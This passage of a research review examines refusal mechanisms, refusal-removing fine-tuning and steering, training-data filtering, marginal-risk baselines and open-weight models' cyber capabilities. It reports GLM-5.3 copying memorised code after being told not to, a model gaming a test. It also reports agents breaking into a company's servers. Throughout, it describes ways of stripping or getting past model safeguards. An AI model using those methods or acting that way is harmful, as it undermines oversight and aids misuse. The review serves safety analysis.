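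Some residuals also made models refuse harmless requests, though this effect was less consistent across models, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. The residuals that most increased judgements of harm did not always cause the most refusals. In Qwen, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of requests that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time. The residual for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time.

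Parts of the harm signal therefore differ by subject, and some can cause refusals even with no general component at the point where the researchers add them. This is the best evidence for the first requirement of the view, although the effects on refusal in Qwen were small. The malware result is evidence against the view. Malware is the only one of the 11 categories that lies wholly within a recognised hazard domain, and its residual hardly affected the models' judgements of harm. If the models rely mostly on the general signal for malware, removing that signal should leave few malware refusals.

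The general and subject-specific signals also interact. Adding a residual at one layer usually strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, and by more than adding random directions did. A subject-specific signal may therefore cause refusals partly by strengthening the general one. It might even restore the general signal after someone removes it at a single layer. Park and colleagues did not test this, because they only added residuals to harmless requests and did not check which harmful requests the models still refused with the general signal removed.

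### Removing one kind of refusal and keeping another

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, came closer to such a test. They studied two kinds of request that Gemma 2 9B normally refuses: requests for harmful content, and questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. The components they found for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.25, or an angle of about 75 degrees.

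At first Gemma refused every harmful request and every question about itself. When the researchers suppressed features linked to harmful content, it refused 55% of harmful requests but still refused every question about itself. When they suppressed features linked to the questions about Gemma, it refused 35% of those questions but still refused 95% of harmful requests. It answered ordinary questions throughout.

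A partly specific mechanism should produce this pattern, but many of the lost refusals did not turn into compliance. An AI judge found that formal refusals of questions about the model fell from 65% to 40%, while deflections, which avoid the question without openly refusing, rose from 35% to 50%. On a compliance scale from 0 to 5, the average rose by 0.85 for harmful requests but by only 0.20 for questions about the model, a change within the margin of error.

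The experiment was also very small, with 10 requests of each kind to find the components and up to 20 to test them. Suppressing the features for harmful content in a late layer also made Gemma somewhat more forthcoming about itself. Khindkar and Povarova still favour two separate mechanisms, but this overlap is also consistent with both kinds of refusal sharing a last step.

Khindkar and Povarova found, as Joad and colleagues had, that a direction could change how the model refused without changing whether it refused. They added the direction for harmful content to Gemma's activity on questions about itself. Gemma still refused most of the questions, but its use of words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens.

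The component for harmful content covers weapons, drugs, hacking and counterfeiting together. The experiment therefore separates dangerous requests from prying ones, but it does not show whether a model also separates different kinds of danger.

Similar evidence comes from a much larger model. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, report removing an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusals on politically sensitive topics while keeping its refusals of harmful requests. This separates refusals by subject, but a developer may have different reasons for training a model to avoid political topics than for training it to refuse questions about weapons, and may use different examples.

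### From everyday harms to weapons

None of these studies calculated separate directions for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks and then removed one to see what happened to the others. Their categories are mostly everyday harms. Park and colleagues divided their 11 categories into 55 subcategories, which include tax planning, cyberbullying and false advertising. Two cover weapons and one covers handling hazardous materials, but none covers biology. A direction averaged over all of "physical harm" could hide differences between refusals about dangerous chemicals and refusals about assault.

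The gap matters because developers may train refusals differently in the weapons domains. If a developer gives biology many more examples, or writes a separate policy for it, the model could learn a stronger subject-specific signal for biology than any in these experiments. Training can separate refusals by subject. Khindkar and Povarova cite work by Alagharu and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model with a different refusal marker for each category and obtained separate directions for the categories.

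Models from different developers may also differ in what makes them refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal responded to harm in two of them and to broader moral content in a third, while the evidence for the fourth was unclear. Refusal that is specific to one subject might therefore exist in one family of models but not in another.

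The behavioural test for a shared mechanism, which alters a model using only cyberattack requests, could also distinguish subject-specific refusal from backup mechanisms. If the altered model still refused 30% of harmful biology requests but almost no cyberattack requests, that would support the subject-specific view. If it refused 15% of each, backup mechanisms or incomplete removal of refusal would be a better explanation.

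## The case that a willing model may still lack the knowledge

Removing refusals adds no information to a model, whether refusal is one mechanism or several. It only gives access to what the model learned in training. If the developer kept a subject out of the training text, or if the subject depends on know-how that people rarely write down, the model will try to answer and get it wrong. A model could therefore comply with 100% of requests in a hazardous domain without giving correct answers.

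A gap in knowledge is also harder to notice than a refusal. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports how two open-weight models did on about 4,000 short factual questions without web access. The larger model answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% incorrectly, leaving only about 5% unanswered. The smaller one answered 91.4% incorrectly. The questions were harmless, but a model without refusals probably also answers hazardous questions when it doesn't know the answer.

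### Willingness and ability in gpt-oss

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to separate what a model will say from what it can do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, since other people might try the same afterwards. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

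The researchers trained gpt-oss in two ways. Anti-refusal training targets only willingness, by teaching the model to comply with unsafe requests. It brought refusal rates close to 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Capability training is meant to improve the model in one domain. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. For cybersecurity, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

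If refusals had been hiding expert ability in every part of biology, removing them should have been enough to match the experts. The table shows the model's results after both kinds of training. The second column shows a helpful-only version of o3, OpenAI's strongest comparison model, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability.

| Biology test | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models | Against human experts |
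|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Lower | About equal | Above the approximate expert score of 20% |
| Unwritten know-how, multiple choice | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below the expert baseline of 54% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Higher | Below the 36.4% of a strong expert |

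When OpenAI repeated the tests on the release version for the model card, o3 also led on unwritten know-how. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1.

These results support only part of the view. Once gpt-oss stopped refusing, it wrote about biological threats well enough to pass the expert score, so it could answer much of that subject. It still fell short on debugging, which means working out why a laboratory procedure failed, even though Wallace and colleagues had noticed the weakness early and added training examples to address it.

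Debugging depends heavily on experience. For the unpublished protocols, scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, then introduced mistakes. Even an expert at the 80th percentile scored only 36.4% on this test. The researchers also used a multiple-choice test of unwritten know-how, which includes some troubleshooting questions. Asking the model the same question many times and taking its most common answer did not raise its score on that test. This is what one would expect if the model lacked the knowledge, rather than recalling it only some of the time.

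Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the browser. The released model had scored zero on the long written answers only because it refused, so removing refusals made a large difference there. The browser supplied outside information. Neither alters the knowledge stored in the model itself.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably favors gpt-oss, because the researchers did not give the others the same training. The shortfall against experts was also measured in a 2025 model. Anthropic's Opus 5 has since scored well above the expert average on a virology test with images, although that test differs from the two protocol tests. A later model may be able to answer questions on a subject that an earlier one could not.

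### Two experiments on filtering

A developer can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by filtering, which means removing text that contains it before the model learns from that text. Two groups tried this and reached different conclusions.

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training text for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, using a filter it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model. It also cut several collections of biology text by about half. To test whether this cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general scores that was trained without the cut. They gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training so that refusals would not distort the comparison. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as one would expect from its general scores.

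The researchers concluded that filtering had not led to "easy wins". They added that an adversary might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology, because halving the biology data had made no visible difference. But they never added the filtered documents back, which they list as a limitation. The comparison with o4-mini tests the effect of the halving but provides little evidence about the separate filter for hazardous text.

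O'Brien and colleagues designed *Deep Ignorance* to isolate the effect of filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied only which documents they removed. Their strong filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 that are typical of hazardous biology. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used the same list, but in the final stage a second program restored documents it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed in that stage to 4.96%. Even the most computationally demanding filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

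A model can score 46% on the biology part of WMDP by always choosing the longest option. To limit such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and checked which answer it gave the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both the reduced set and this version.

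| Training text | Remaining multiple-choice questions | Options not shown together | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models lost little general ability. They still scored 9 to 10 points above chance on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps because they could rule out unlikely options. When they couldn't compare the options, they did no better than guessing, or only barely better.

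The filtered models' lack of knowledge also persisted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added afterward could withstand. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid those safeguards.

This durability matters because a model can lack an answer for two reasons. It may never have learned the relevant knowledge, which is what *Deep Ignorance* aims for, or its developer may have suppressed knowledge that is still in the weights, which researchers call unlearning. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), suppressed models fully recovered their knowledge after fine-tuning on a small number of relevant examples. Examples from either the biology or the cyber part of WMDP also restored knowledge in the other. Cybersecurity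 text cannot teach virology, so the virology must still have been in the model.

### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is strictness. Text repeats itself, and a fact that appears in many documents will survive a cut that removes only some of them. Suppose ten documents contain the same fact, and a developer drops each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the fact disappears altogether is

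P(all ten removed) = p¹⁰

If the developer removes a random half of the collection, p is 0.5 and the chance of removing all ten articles is about 0.1%. The word list used by O'Brien and colleagues caught about 98% of the hazardous papers in a test set, and with p at 0.98 the chance is about 82%. Real documents are not independent, since a list of technical terms might miss all ten articles if they are plainly worded, but the difference is large enough to explain much of the disagreement.

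Strict filtering removes harmless text too. When the test set included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents that the word list flagged were hazardous.

O'Brien and colleagues' comparison was also better controlled, because their models were alike except for the filtering. OpenAI's gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products, so some other difference between them could have hidden a modest effect of filtering. *Deep Ignorance* tested recall of facts, whereas several of the gpt-oss tests involve reasoning about a procedure, which a model might manage with fewer facts.

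A model's size may also affect how well filtering keeps hazardous knowledge out of it. gpt-oss has about 117 billion parameters and was trained on trillions of tokens. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and they cite evidence that models can infer general knowledge from clues spread across their training text. A large enough model might infer a hazardous fact from documents that are each harmless.

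### Later tests of filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, directly tested how model size changes the effect of filtering training data. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical content as a stand-in for hazardous material and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing for medicine by a factor of about 30, and removing individual tokens was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of more than 7,000.

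Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is evidence against the worry about size, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models did about as well as random guessing.

Removing individual tokens from the training data works better than removing whole documents because hazardous material often sits inside harmless documents. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from snippets quoted in English web pages. A filter that works on whole pages has to either keep such snippets or discard the rest of the page with them.

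Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Data Filtering* that a model was slow to relearn knowledge filtered from its training data. They trained a small, 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia without its biology articles. It needed 85 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an unfiltered model, or 92 million when they also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model that had learned biology and then had that knowledge suppressed needed 13 million.

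Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a less encouraging figure in *DETER*, which also used medicine as a stand-in. Their filtered model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of further training to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. When they also penalized the model during its original training for predicting medical text well, it needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many.

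A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, far too short to contain the medical knowledge that the filter removed. The model may have learned the style and vocabulary of medical papers, or it may have already known much of the content from the biology left in its training data. Either way, a model's ability to predict text on a subject may recover well before its ability to answer questions about it, so the token counts from these experiments are hard to compare.

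Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They dispute that the models resist further training because information is missing, though the retest used much shorter training runs than the original study. If they are right, the models still lack the knowledge when released, but nobody can rely on further training to leave them that way.

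Filtering can therefore produce a willing model that doesn't know the answers. The evidence for this is good for models of up to about 7 billion parameters, but much weaker for models the size of gpt-oss, because no one has published a controlled comparison at that scale.

### Why biology is easier to leave out than cyberattack

Hazardous biology is fairly easy to filter out because it consists largely of precise facts from a specialist literature with its own vocabulary. A list of terms can find most of it while leaving more than 90% of the documents in place. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering works for scientific knowledge but not for toxic language or a tendency to go along with harmful requests, which require no precise facts and can arise from almost any text.

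Models that work with biological sequences instead of language show the same separation. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of ESM3-open, whose developers left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data. The model became much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but only slightly worse on other proteins.

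The knowledge used in cyberattacks has no such boundary, because a programmer looking for a flaw to fix reads code in the same way as an attacker looking for one to exploit. A developer could remove hacking manuals from the training data, but most of the skill comes from ordinary text about programming, networks and operating systems. Removing that text would ruin the model for its main commercial use. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on text with a focus on science, mathematics and coding.

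None of these studies tried to filter out cybersecurity text, so the contrast rests more on argument than on experiment. O'Brien and colleagues used cybersecurity documents as examples of text that their second filter should keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* indirectly supports the contrast. It says that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it covers a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrower behaviour, and attacking a computer is arguably a narrow use of a broad skill.

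The gpt-oss results fit the view that a willing model may still lack the knowledge. The original model never refused in the cybersecurity tests, so anti-refusal training had nothing to remove. Training on 264 practice challenges slightly raised its score on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many connected steps, every model scored zero without hints.

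Wallace and colleagues traced most of the failures to weaknesses largely unrelated to security. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. A developer who fixes those weaknesses to improve ordinary programming will also improve the model's attacks, even without adding any text about hacking. This has probably happened since, as OpenAI agents broke into the servers of a real company, Hugging Face, in 2026.

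So two models with no refusals could differ sharply in what they can answer. A model trained on strictly filtered text might fail on hazardous biology but still be as capable at cyberattacks as its general programming skill allows. Chemistry is probably like biology, since it also has a specialist literature, but these experiments did not test it separately.

### Supplying what is missing

One objection is that a user can easily give the model the knowledge it lacks by connecting it to a search engine, pasting in a document or training it further.

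If the missing facts are written down somewhere, giving them to the model largely makes up for its lack of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested their models with and without the abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's handling of hazardous biology made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both supplied the abstract and trained the model further.

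O'Brien and colleagues point out, however, that a person who can give the model the right document could have read it without the model. The model may still help by finding the document or explaining it, but the missing fact came from the search. How much that help matters is a question about uplift.

Further training is harder to rule out as a way to supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of training is not a lot, because anyone who can run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text. The WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they are relatively harmless, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. It is unknown how much of it an adversary would need.

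Neither browsing nor extra training helped much where gpt-oss lacked a skill. It could not find the unpublished protocols with its browser, and the training on debugging did not bring it up to the experts' level. It also had a browser in the cybersecurity challenges, but did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time.

Asking a model the same questions with and without the relevant documents can show whether it lacks facts or skill. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* succeeded only when given the documents, so they lacked facts. A model that still fails when given all the relevant documents lacks skill, which a search engine cannot supply.

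## The case that only added capability matters

A model can answer a hazardous question correctly without making anyone more dangerous. If the person asking could have found the same answer in a library that afternoon, the model has just saved them time. Some researchers therefore measure risk only by how much the model adds to what people could do without it, not by whether it is willing to answer or how much it knows.

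On this view, a refusal-removed model could answer every biology request correctly and add no risk, as long as the answers were already easy to find and use. A model that refused 95% of the same requests could add a lot of risk if its answers to the other 5% included something nobody could get elsewhere. Dombrowski and colleagues' rough estimate of danger, compliance multiplied by knowledge, would probably mistakenly rank the first model as more dangerous.

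### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument in detail. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as Llama 2 or the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers define marginal risk as the additional risk society faces from open models, compared with closed models, existing technology such as web search, or some other reference point.

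Their example from biology shows why the comparison matters. One group of researchers found that open language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Another pointed out that the same information is on the internet. Both findings can be true, but someone who saw only the first could reach a completely different conclusion from someone who saw only the second.

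The framework has six steps. An analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, since a lone hacker and a government will work differently. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst can estimate the added risk only after these steps. The last two steps are to consider how easily society could defend against that added risk and to state the assumptions behind the estimate.

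Emails that trick a particular person into giving up a password are a simple case. Criminals wrote them long before language models existed, so the risk without these models is already well above zero. Email filters already catch some of them, whether a person or a model wrote them. Counting how many such emails a model can write therefore overstates the added risk, which is the extra harm from the emails that get past the filters.

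Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open models made them much easier for non-experts to produce, and there were already victims.

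Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. The biosecurity study, for example, did not establish the existing risk or give evidence of added risk. They cited two early biology uplift studies that found no significant advantage over the internet, though the models tested are now long out of date. They concluded that research had not yet shown how large the marginal risk was for most threats. Dismissing a hazard on these grounds would require the stronger finding that the marginal risk is small.

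The low rating for security flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are now less certain. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can build complete working attacks on software without human help. The framework can accommodate this, because an analyst who repeated the fourth step today would have different evidence.

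### Comparisons inside safety thresholds

Developers' own thresholds include a version of the same comparison. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors that allows them to create known biological threats", in the wording given by Wallace and colleagues (2025). "Counterfactual" means that novices' results with the model count only so far as they exceed what the novices would have achieved without it. "Novice" and "known" narrow the test further, so a model that helped only experts, or helped only with new threats, might not meet it.

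In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to automate their work and attack on a larger scale. The relevant comparison is with what a skilled team could do with its existing staff and tools.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which the company applied to Opus 5, concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The word "help" in CB-1 also implies a comparison, because a model does not significantly help people who would have done just as well without it.

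None of this wording specifies what the person would have without the model, which could be a library, a search engine or another AI model. OpenAI had to choose this baseline when it released gpt-oss. Because a developer can do little about misuse after publishing a model's weights, the company put more emphasis than in earlier releases on what Wallace and colleagues call differential harm, the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology. They therefore compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and judged that it might add a small amount of biological capability.

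The choice of baseline can determine the result. Suppose a model helps novices much more than a search engine does, but no more than a model they could already download. It may cross a threshold when compared with the search engine, yet add nothing to what the downloadable model already provides.

### The moving baseline

Suppose that 2 in 100 novices could complete some dangerous task with a search engine, 10 in 100 if they also had the best open-weight model, and 11 in 100 if they had a new model instead. The new model adds 9 successes per 100 people compared with the search engine alone, and 1 compared with the open-weight model. A government that wants to know how much AI has changed the danger needs the first figure, but a developer deciding whether to release the new model needs the second, because the open-weight model will remain available either way.

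It makes sense to give the comparison group open-weight models, because real attackers can get them, with or without refusals, and ordinary people use them too. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight models from China.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that a 100-million-token run against simulated computer networks costs about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

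But Kapoor and colleagues note that a lack of expertise and the cost of computing may still keep people from using an open model, even though anyone can download it. A researcher who gives everyone in the comparison group a working copy may be giving them something that most novices would never have set up. That would make the baseline too high and understate the new model's uplift. A fair baseline for novices is whatever they actually use, which may be much less capable than the best open-weight model.

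How high the baseline could go depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The best measurements of this lag are for cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

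AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to bring out their best performance. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, in overall capability, so GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months overall but only four in cyber capability.

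These estimates went out of date quickly. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker.

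Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI assessed it in September and found it the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks so far, about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A researcher who planned an uplift study in June using the best open-weight model as the baseline would have had to replace that baseline twice by September.

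Other tests suggest different gaps between GLM-5.3 and closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the model six to seven months behind closed ones, based on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines cyber results. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for its own Mythos model. The security company Irregular found a much larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, although the scenarios were not identical.

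In other tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, and got correct answers that way. If this goes unnoticed in a capability test, the score will be too high, and so will any baseline that depends on it.

The choice of baseline also affects what can be concluded about refusals from these results. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They conclude that the weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious users.

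That conclusion is easiest to defend when the comparison is with a closed model. People who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency that includes CAISI. Better refusals in GLM-5.3 would therefore have stopped some casual users but few determined ones. Kimi K3's safeguards also allowed offensive work, so compared with that model, GLM-5.3 adds only its extra skill. Anthropic sells models that compete with Z.ai's, but CAISI's separate finding supports Anthropic's account of GLM-5.3's capability.

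The lag also helps estimate the risk of a release. If an equally capable open-weight model will appear in four months anyway, a developer who releases one today brings the danger forward by four months. The release adds the harm done in that time and prevents defenders from using it to build protections. This is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. After Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the defenders it gave access to found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

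For biology, the baseline is much less certain. AISI warns that its cyber estimates do not extend to other capabilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a general lag of four to eight months based on external data, but that figure may not hold for a subject that some developers filter out of their training text. OpenAI's wording about novices makes a biology threshold explicitly depend on this comparison, even though biology is where the comparison is least well measured.

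### Many small increments

Comparing each model with the one before it has a weakness. Let r₀ be the risk before any capable models existed, and rₙ the risk after the nth release. The increments add up to the whole change:

(r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (rₙ − rₙ₋₁) = rₙ − r₀

Limiting the risk that each release may add does not limit the total risk, because there can be any number of releases. Suppose the chance of a serious attack in a given year is 1%, and every developer accepts a release that raises it by less than one percentage point. Twelve releases that each add 0.8 points would all be acceptable, and together they would raise the chance to 10.6%.

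Small increases in capability are also hard to detect, as with the narrow gaps between gpt-oss and other open-weight models on some biology tests. Many of them could add up to a large increase even if no single comparison showed a clear difference. Because nobody can recall published weights, the baseline for the next comparison does not go back down.

Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that it still describes each decision correctly. Withholding the twelfth model would prevent an increase of 0.8 points, not 9.6, because the other eleven would still be available. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues similarly in Hall's article that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable ones.

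They can also reply that risk does not have to rise with every release, because defences change too. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in an open letter that open-weight models help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. CBS News reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. The companies' argument is more convincing for software than for biology, because a developer can repair a software flaw once someone finds it, while people remain vulnerable to a pathogen long after scientists have identified it.

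The first reply works well for a developer whose model is no better than those already in circulation, but poorly for the developer of the most capable model, because nothing comparable is available yet and releasing it would raise the baseline for every later developer. The reply also does not answer the objection to the rule itself, because twelve developers can each correctly say that their own model adds little risk while the total risk grows to ten times its original level.

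One remedy is to also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as a search engine and no AI model, and to limit the total increase over that baseline. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows this, since they say analysts may use other baselines, including hypothetical ones. But the limit would fall on whoever released the model that reached it, even if earlier developers had caused most of the increase. It would also achieve little if some developers ignored it, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot by itself bring about coordination.

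## Whether compliance learned on one hazard carries over to others

To estimate the risk added by removing a model's refusals, an analyst has to know which hazardous subjects the model will then answer questions about. If compliance carries over from one hazard to another, someone who alters a model only to get help with cyberattacks, and then publishes it, also releases a model that tries to answer questions about biological weapons. Research on refusal directions gives reasons both to expect this and to doubt it, but only tests of the model's behaviour can measure how far compliance carries over.

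### A test of every pair of domains

To test transfer cleanly, researchers would fine-tune three copies of the same safety-trained model, one to comply with biology requests, one with chemistry requests and one with cyberattack requests. They would then measure each copy's compliance rate in all three domains. Six of the nine results would measure transfer, because they would come from domains the copy was not fine-tuned on.

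The original model's compliance rate in each domain matters as much as the final one. Let C₀ⱼ be the original model's rate in domain j, and let Cᵢⱼ be the rate in domain j after training on domain i alone. A simple measure of transfer from i to j is

T = (Cᵢⱼ − C₀ⱼ) / (Cⱼⱼ − C₀ⱼ)

T is the rise in compliance in domain j caused by training on domain i, divided by the rise caused by training on domain j directly. If T is 1, training on domain i raised compliance in domain j as much as direct training did, and if T is 0, it had no effect.

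Here are some invented compliance rates:

| Trained on | Biology | Chemistry | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| Biology | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Chemistry | 80% | 95% | 94% |
| Cyberattack | 35% | 40% | 96% |

Transfer is (95 − 60) / (96 − 60), or 0.97, from biology to cyberattack, and (35 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 0.33, from cyberattack to biology. If refusal were one shared mechanism, both figures should be close to 1. An uneven result like this would suggest that biology refusals depend partly on something that cyberattack training does not change.

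For this test, researchers would also have to keep the other domains out of each training set, which means dropping requests about toxins, since these belong to both biology and chemistry. They would need another copy of the model fine-tuned only on harmless questions, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too. Someone competent would have to grade the content of the answers, since a model can stop refusing and still write nothing useful. The following experiments each meet only some of these conditions.

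### Llama 2 and the copyright questions

An early experiment accidentally came close to a clean test of whether compliance carries over from one hazard to others. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat models to comply with harmful requests. They first measured refusals on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful instructions, but found it too narrow because it had no instructions about biological weapons and 24 of its instructions were slight variations of a single question about bombs.

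They therefore made their own test, RefusalBench, which has 783 questions in seven categories: hate, harassment, illegal activity, homicide, misinformation, hacking, and a miscellaneous group with many questions about biological and other weapons. They wrote some questions in each category and asked GPT-4 to generate similar ones.

Refusals almost disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning, although the counts differ between versions of the paper. In one version, there were 744 refusals (95%) before fine-tuning and 5 (0.6%) afterwards. In another, an automatic search for stock phrases found 618 before and 3 afterwards, and a person who read all 783 of the fine-tuned model's answers found 4.

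These results don't measure transfer, because the training examples covered the same seven categories as the test questions. Lermen and colleagues later added an eighth category, with 103 questions about copyright, which they had left out of the training. The altered model refused 1.9% of all 886 questions, or about 17. If 5 of those refusals were in the seven trained categories, about 12 were in copyright, so the model refused roughly 12% of questions in the untrained category and 0.6% in the trained ones.

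After learning to comply with requests about crime and weapons, the model also complied with about 88% of requests on a subject it had not been trained on. This looks like strong but incomplete transfer.

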